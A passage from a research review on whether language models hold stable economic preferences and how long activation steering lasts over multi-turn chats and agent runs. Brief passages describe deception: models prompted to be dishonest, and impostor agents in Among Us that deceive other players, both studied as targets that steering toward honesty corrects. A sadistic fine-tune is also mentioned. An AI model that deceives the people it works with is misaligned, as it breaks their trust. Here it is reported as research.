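The vector could instead measure how well an option complies with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues argue against this partly because steering could make Gemma choose a task that went against its persona. A more serious limit is that the steering result comes from one model. In the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B, a similar vector predicted choices but didn't control them. The predictions also didn't carry over between the default Qwen and a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic. Larger models may keep the preferences of different personas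 more separate.

### No preference, or one that depends on context

Someone who haggles with a market trader and splits a restaurant bill evenly with a friend doesn't lack preferences about money. Their preferences depend on the context. In the random utility model, this means that an option's value v depends on both the option x and the context c:

u = v(x, c) + λε

If a model's preference depends on context, which includes the persona, the role and the story, its choices in one context should predict its choices among new options in that same context. If the model has no preference, its earlier choices should predict the new ones only when the new question calls for the same stock answer.

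In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) suggest that such dependence could arise because a model infers a guiding principle from each scenario, so a small change in the scenario can lead it to infer a different principle. They compared answers to 23 general questions with choices in specific situations. On average, the chance of following a given principle shifted by 37 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 36 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The shift was smallest for questions about equality and fairness, at 20 and 25 points, although that category had only five general questions.

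Not all of those shifts show inconsistency. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of the related scenarios, a car can avoid five pedestrians by hitting two other people. A person with stable values could reasonably answer the two differently, because the scenario sacrifices two people rather than one.

Medical decisions provide better evidence of a preference that holds within a context. Yamin and colleagues also asked the models in their diagnosis experiment to state how heavily they weighed each outcome. These stated weights matched between 24% and 58% of a model's decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for weights estimated from the decisions. The models described how they chose poorly, but a few weights could capture the structure of their choices within one prompt. However, these percentages don't measure how well the weights predict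 new cases.

Together with the results from Gemma 3, this suggests that models have preferences that depend on context, rather than no preferences at all. The evidence is strongest for choices between tasks. The case for no stable preference is stronger for patience in the job search. Cook and colleagues allowed a model's discount factor to differ between stories, but tested whether it stayed the same when the numbers changed within a story. For several models it didn't. A change of context can't explain that, but a shortcut in the calculation could.

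### Rewording against changing the payoffs

If the type of question determines the answer, as the sceptical view holds, rewording a problem should change choices as much as changing its payoffs does, even in one-shot tasks that require almost no calculation. The other explanations don't predict this.

The results from Cook and colleagues allow a rough test of this explanation. The best advice for Player A is an even split in the pie game and an offer of nothing in the dictator game. Moving from the pie game to the dictator game changes the payoffs but keeps the adviser wording, while moving from the first-person to the third-person dictator game changes the wording and keeps the payoffs. For the job search, the comparison is between the effect of raising the average wage by one standard deviation and the largest gap between stories. The table gives each change, calculated from the published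 regressions, in percentage points of the pot for the games and in dollars of reservation wage for the job search.

| Model | One-shot: new payoffs | One-shot: new wording | Job search: higher average wage | Job search: new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 49 points | 0 points | $30 | $15 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 59 points | 28 points | $24 | $42 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 47 points | 22 points | $27 | $22 |
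| Phi 4 | 2 points | 9 points | $42 | $21 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 20 points | 8 points | $47 | $16 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 15 points | 12 points | $48 | $3 |
| OLMo 2 | 3 points | 3 points | $38 | $32 |

The prediction fails for most models. In the one-shot games, wording mattered at least as much as payoffs only for Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which recommended about half regardless of the rules. In the job search, wording mattered more than payoffs only for Mistral Small 3.1. OLMo 2 comes closest to the sceptic's description in both tasks.

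The comparison isn't exact. The size of a standard deviation in the average wage depends on the scenarios the researchers chose, and wider variation in wages would have made the payoff effect larger. The new wordings also change the recipient or the norms that apply, so a model with a context-dependent preference might respond to them too.

A proper test would therefore separate the effect of paraphrasing from the effect of changing the story. Researchers could write ten versions of the same job offer, keeping the worker, the benefit and the wages but varying the sentences and the order of the facts. They could do the same for a dictator game in which the price of giving varies. A model with a context-dependent preference should respond to the payoffs and perhaps to a new story, but hardly at all to a paraphrase. If paraphrases changed its choices as much as the payoffs did in both tasks,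 the sceptic would be right that the model has no stable preference. If this happened only in the job search, the difficulty of that task would be the more likely cause.

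## Steering over many turns of conversation or action

Each job-search question began a new conversation, whereas in a multi-turn run the model reads its own past replies and its choices can change what happens next. Steering might weaken during such a run, or it might hold while the model's output becomes incoherent. Either could happen even if each decision were easy on its own.

### How a small push can build up

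A language model adds each token it writes to the text before it computes the next, as Fan and colleagues describe. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The queries and keys determine how much each token attends to earlier ones. A token's value is the information it passes to later tokens, in proportion to how much they attend to it.

Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can store these instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store is called the key–value (KV) cache, and many systems keep it from one turn to the next.

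Suppose a researcher adds a patience vector at layer 20 to every token the model writes.

1. The model starts its reply, and the researcher adds the vector to the first token's activation at layer 20.
2. Layer 21 computes that token's key and value from the altered activation, so both carry a trace of the push. The model stores them.
3. The second token gets its own push at layer 20. At layer 21, it also takes in part of the first token's stored value, and with it part of the first push.
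4. The layers above do the same, each working from activations that the layer below has already altered.
5. In the next turn, the model still reads the stored keys and values from its earlier replies, while the researcher goes on adding the vector to each new token.

The push can't grow forever this way, because the attention weights at each layer add up to 1. Its size depends on the share of attention that goes to steered tokens, which is small at first, when most of the text comes from the user, and can rise as the model's replies fill the conversation. In a simplified example, each of 20 later layers increases the push by 5% times that share. If a fifth of attention goes to steered tokens, the push grows by a factor of 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.2. If nine-tenths does, the factor is 1.045²⁰ ≈ 2.4, about twice as large at the same steering strength. Real layers are not this simple, and some may counteract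 the push.

*Improving Activation Steering*, a summary of the paper *Prompt–Activation Duality* by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), calls this problem KV-cache contamination. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards various personas, its replies became less coherent from turn to turn, even where a single reply had looked fine. Describing the persona in a prompt caused no such decline under the same conditions, so the length of the conversation alone does not explain it.

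Their remedy imitates the effect of a system prompt. They measure how the prompt changes the model's attention, then add those smaller changes directly, using a gate that sets how much each token receives. The average drift in coherence shrank from −18.6 to −1.9, and expression of the persona at turn ten rose from 78.0% to 93.1%. These results are good evidence that standard steering intervenes in a poor place, but they are less conclusive about the role of the cache, because the new method changes the size, location and timing of the intervention at once.

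Damage can also build up in a simpler way, because the model processes the text of its earlier replies and may imitate a repetitive one. To separate this effect from that of the stored activations, a researcher could switch the vector off after ten turns and continue the conversation in two copies of the model. One would keep its cache, and the other would process the same text again without the vector. Both would have the same text, so any difference between them would have to come from the stored activations.

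### What happened over 5 to 20 turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested steering over 20-turn conversations. They steered Qwen3-8B to bring up a chosen topic, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, regardless of what the user asked. Each conversation began with a request, followed by 19 fixed follow-up messages that made sense only in light of the earlier replies. They ran each method in 30 conversations, and a second language model rated whether each reply included the topic and whether it was fluent.

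The table compares the average of the first three turns with that of the last three.

| Method | Includes the topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Vector cleaned of confounds | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With the standard vector, a simple difference between average activations, half of the replies included the topic at the end of the conversation, the same share as at the beginning, but most of them had become repetitive. With the system prompt, the model still wrote well but increasingly left the topic out.

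Some of the standard vector's problems were present on the first turn, when a third of its replies were not fluent. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the first turn, so a setting that was barely tolerable in one reply was then used for twenty.

Their cleaned vector is meant to exclude whatever else the examples of a topic share, such as style or length. It starts as the difference between the topic's average activation and the average across many topics. It then keeps only the directions along which this topic's examples lie far from the overall average and other topics' examples mostly don't. Suppose the average squared distance along one direction is 9 for the target topic and 1 for the others. The difference is +8, so the direction is kept. Along another direction the figures are 16 and 20, so the difference is −4 and the direction is dropped, even though the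 target topic's examples lie farther from the average along it than along the first.

A separate test supports this account of what the cleaning does. The researchers deliberately introduced a confound by drawing about 90% of their training examples from one cluster of subjects. The uncleaned vector then pointed mostly towards that cluster, and its score on single replies fell by 46%, while the cleaned vector's score fell by only 12%.

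The cleaned vector also left traces in the cache on every turn, but four-fifths of the replies were still good at the end, so stored steering doesn't have to ruin a conversation. The effect depends largely on what the vector contains and how strongly the researcher applies it. The cleaned vector's lead over the system prompt is less certain, because it is a modest nine percentage points and each figure is based on about 90 replies from 30 conversations.

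Another way to protect a conversation is to steer only the tokens that need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it towards honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played the user.

One of their methods measures where each token lies along the direction for the trait and moves any token below a threshold to the same distance above it. With a threshold of 5, a token at 2 moves to 8, a token at 4.9 moves to 5.1, and a token at 7 stays where it is. Uniform steering strong enough to move the first token to 8 would add 6 to all three, pushing the others to 10.9 and 13, much further than necessary.

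Both approaches kept the model honest for 5 turns and compassionate for 10, despite a standing instruction in the prompt to behave otherwise. Uniform steering produced the most repetition, and its responses became less coherent over the ten-turn conversations. They stayed coherent in the five-turn conversations, but those also involved a different trait. The usual problem with vectors in these experiments was that the model kept the trait or topic but lost the ability to write well.

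### Why the studies disagree about prompts

Kang and colleagues found that prompts remained stable, while Xenos and colleagues found that they lost a fifth of their effect. These findings conflict much less when we consider coherence and content separately. Kang and colleagues set out to explain a decline in coherence, and every reply stayed fluent under the system prompt in the 20-turn test. The two studies can therefore disagree only about whether the model kept following the prompt.

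The two studies used different tasks. A persona is a manner of speaking that suits almost any reply, whereas a topic such as islands competes with whatever the user wants to discuss, and each follow-up message can draw the model away from it. The second test also lasted longer and used a newer model, so a prompt could keep working for ten turns in one study and weaken by the twentieth in the other without the results contradicting each other.

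Steering may also weaken because the instruction gets further back in the text as the conversation grows. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens and each gets ten times as much attention as an ordinary token. After 300 further tokens, the instruction receives 200/(200 + 300), or 40%, of the model's attention. After 6,000 tokens, the most the model could write in 20 replies of up to 300 tokens each, it receives about 3%. Models can learn to keep attending to their instructions, so the real decline may be much smaller. Repeating the instruction every few turns would show whether distance is the cause.

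The user's messages can also shift a model that nobody has steered. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared three models' activations in their default role with their activations while playing hundreds of characters. They used the difference to measure how far a model had moved from its usual persona. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that persona in coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

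This movement mostly followed the latest user message rather than building up gradually. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one reply to the next. A steering experiment therefore needs an unsteered model that receives the same messages. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the vector a change that the conversation caused. A practical task such as judging job offers would probably cause little drift of this kind, although a model can keep its default persona and still change how it weighs money against time.

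### The same strength in a chat and in an agent

Many models now work as agents that plan and call software tools. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, asked whether a steering vector tuned in ordinary chat works the same way in an agent. The agents used ReAct, a common format in which the model alternates between writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. Pinto has since revised the paper, changing its title and main measure.

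The behaviour studied was whether a model declined a request. As steering strength rises, its effect usually follows an S-shaped curve, with almost no effect at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. The revised paper compares the strength needed for half the effect in chat and when the model acts as an agent. Llama 3.1 8B needed about a fifth more strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B needed less.

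It is easy to misjudge such a shift by testing at only one strength. In this invented example, steering reaches half of its full effect at a strength of 10 in chat and 8 in the agent, and the two curves have the same shape.

| Steering strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Agent's effect relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 12% | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 times |
| 14 | 98% | 99.8% | 1.0 times |

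A researcher who tested only a strength of 14 would report that the vector carries over perfectly, while one who tested only 6 would report that agents are far easier to steer. The first version of the paper relied on ratios like those in the last column, but those ratios often changed with steering strength in the revised analysis.

The evidence for an upward shift is weak. It comes only from Llama, and the margin of error just includes zero under a stricter rule for fitting the curve. The downward shifts are better established, and they are enough to show that a setting tuned in chat can be wrong for an agent.

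In the three models where Pinto measured it, the vector's push on the agent's later layers was between 0.83 and 1.16 times as large as in chat. The models therefore received about the same push in both settings but responded to it differently. The size of the surrounding activations does not explain the shifts either. These activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agents, which made the same push relatively stronger, so every model, including Llama, should have needed less steering strength.

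The direction of the shift was also hard to predict. Pinto found a measure that ranked the first few models perfectly and used it to forecast that Gemma 3 12B would need more steering strength as an agent, but it needed much less. For now, the only safe course is to measure the effect across the full range of steering strengths in the setting where the model will be used.

It is unclear whether any of this comes from steering accumulating over turns. Pinto's agents reprocessed the entire transcript at each turn instead of reusing the cache. This does not remove earlier steering, as Pinto acknowledges in the revised paper, because processing the same text with the same vector produces the same keys and values. In the first version, Pinto traced the difference to the ReAct format itself and said it arose before the model had read any tool result, which would make accumulation an unlikely cause.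 Pinto designed an experiment to confirm this by editing the format while keeping the task fixed, but did not run it.

Changing the task from a dictator game to a job search might move the curve as much as changing the format does. Cook and colleagues tried a range of strengths, which makes a simple mismatch in strength less likely. Still, a vector that seems ineffective in one task may work there at a different strength.

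### When each choice changes the next situation

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) tested the same intervention in one-shot games and in scenarios where each action leads to a new situation. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the method makes small changes to the weights that produce queries, keys and values, and to those that combine the results, so the size and direction of the steering depend on the text. The altered keys and values enter the cache by design. The researchers trained the changes once for each model, on pairs of better and worse responses, and did not retrain them for the new tasks.

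In the dictator and ultimatum games, the researchers steered each model towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness and checked whether its offers and acceptances shifted in the same direction as people's do in that mood. A match earned two points and an ambiguous change earned one, for a maximum of 30. In the branching scenarios, they steered the models towards prosocial, self-interested or antisocial behaviour and scored how well the models achieved the goal, out of 100. The table compares MetaSteer with an existing reference method for each task.

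| Model | Games: reference | Games: MetaSteer | Scenarios: reference | Scenarios: MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 15 | 40.1 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 20 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 22 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 17 | 45.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18 | 16 | 36.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 17 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

MetaSteer beat the reference in both tasks for five of the six models. But in the games, a model whose offers moved up or down at random would score about 15. Four of the six models scored between 15 and 17, so only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B clearly did better than chance. The gains in the scenarios were more even, at about four to six points for every model except Qwen3 1.7B.

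The researchers steered towards emotions in one task and social traits in the other, so the two tasks don't test the same preference. The scenario scores cover whole paths, so they don't show whether the effect weakened between the first action and the last. The comparison does show that a steering method can remain useful when actions have consequences, even in a model like Gemma 2 9B, which it barely moved in the intended direction in one-shot games.

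Herbster and colleagues found a more dramatic effect in Among Us, a game in which a few impostors win by deceiving the other players, called crewmates. When they steered only the two impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 80% with the mirroring method described above, and to 95% with a second method, which moves every low token to a fixed target. The steering therefore affected play over many turns, even though the game rewarded deception.

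The impostors may have lost partly because steering made them play worse, and not only because it made them more honest. The second method, which had the larger effect on the game, was also the one that reduced Llama's general abilities when the researchers steered it towards honesty. Counting the impostors' lies as well as their losses would separate these two explanations.

### Preferences that affect advice but not performance

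An unsteered preference can also show strongly in one kind of behaviour and not at all in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 entities. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The two rankings closely matched, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

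The models were then told that a correct answer would earn a donation for a particular entity. On short reading questions, two models did slightly better when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no reliable difference. Even in the model with the clearest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred entities.

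On tasks that required several steps and tools, none of the five models performed measurably better for its five most preferred entities than for its five least preferred. This is weak evidence of no effect, because comparing only these entities gave too few attempts to detect an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. On the larger of two sets of tasks, each group had 1,325 attempts. If about half succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly four percentage points.

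The results also don't show that preferences disappear over many steps. Unlike a donation question, a tool-using task measures how well the model works rather than what it chooses, and training a model to be helpful encourages it to work equally well for everyone. A job seeker's decisions are choices, so they are more like the donation questions. A better test of whether a preference lasts would let the agent make choices along the way, such as how to divide a budget between two charities over 20 rounds.

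### What this means for economic preferences

Most of these studies measured topics, personality traits, emotions or refusals, not how heavily a model weighs money, fairness or time over many turns. We therefore can't infer from them how long a steered discount factor would last.

The closest evidence comes from Abels and colleagues, whose persona prompts still worked in games of up to five rounds. This fits the finding that prompts can keep their effect over short conversations, but it doesn't cover control vectors or longer runs. Sun and Zhang, who used control vectors in one-shot games, describe repeated play as the natural next step.

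Repeated play would add another difficulty, because cooperation depends partly on what a player expects from the other side. Sun and Zhang built one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others. The second had more effect on the model's predictions of what a partner would do. A vector that makes a model generous might therefore fail to keep it cooperating if the model still predicts that its partner will cheat. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the generosity had faded.

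Some findings should apply more directly to economic choices because they concern how steering works rather than what it targets. If a vector damages a model's output over time, choice noise (λ) may rise while the preference stays the same. Such damage can't explain the randomness in the Federal Reserve study, which asked each question in isolation, but it could add to the randomness in a real deployment.

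The amount of text also matters. A model that answers "yes" or "no" each day might write 100 tokens over 20 turns, compared with up to 6,000 in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues. If the researcher steers only the tokens the model writes, much less steering should build up with such short answers. A model that reasons at length before each decision would be closer to the conditions in which the standard vector failed.

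McCall's job search model is well suited to testing whether steering lasts, because its reservation wage is constant. Researchers could give a steered model and an unsteered copy the same new offer each day in one long conversation, and ask each for the lowest wage it would accept. If a patience vector raised that wage by $20 on the first day but only $5 on the twentieth, the steering would have faded. If the average gap stayed at $20 but the answers came to vary more between runs, the preference would have lasted but the choices would have become noisier.
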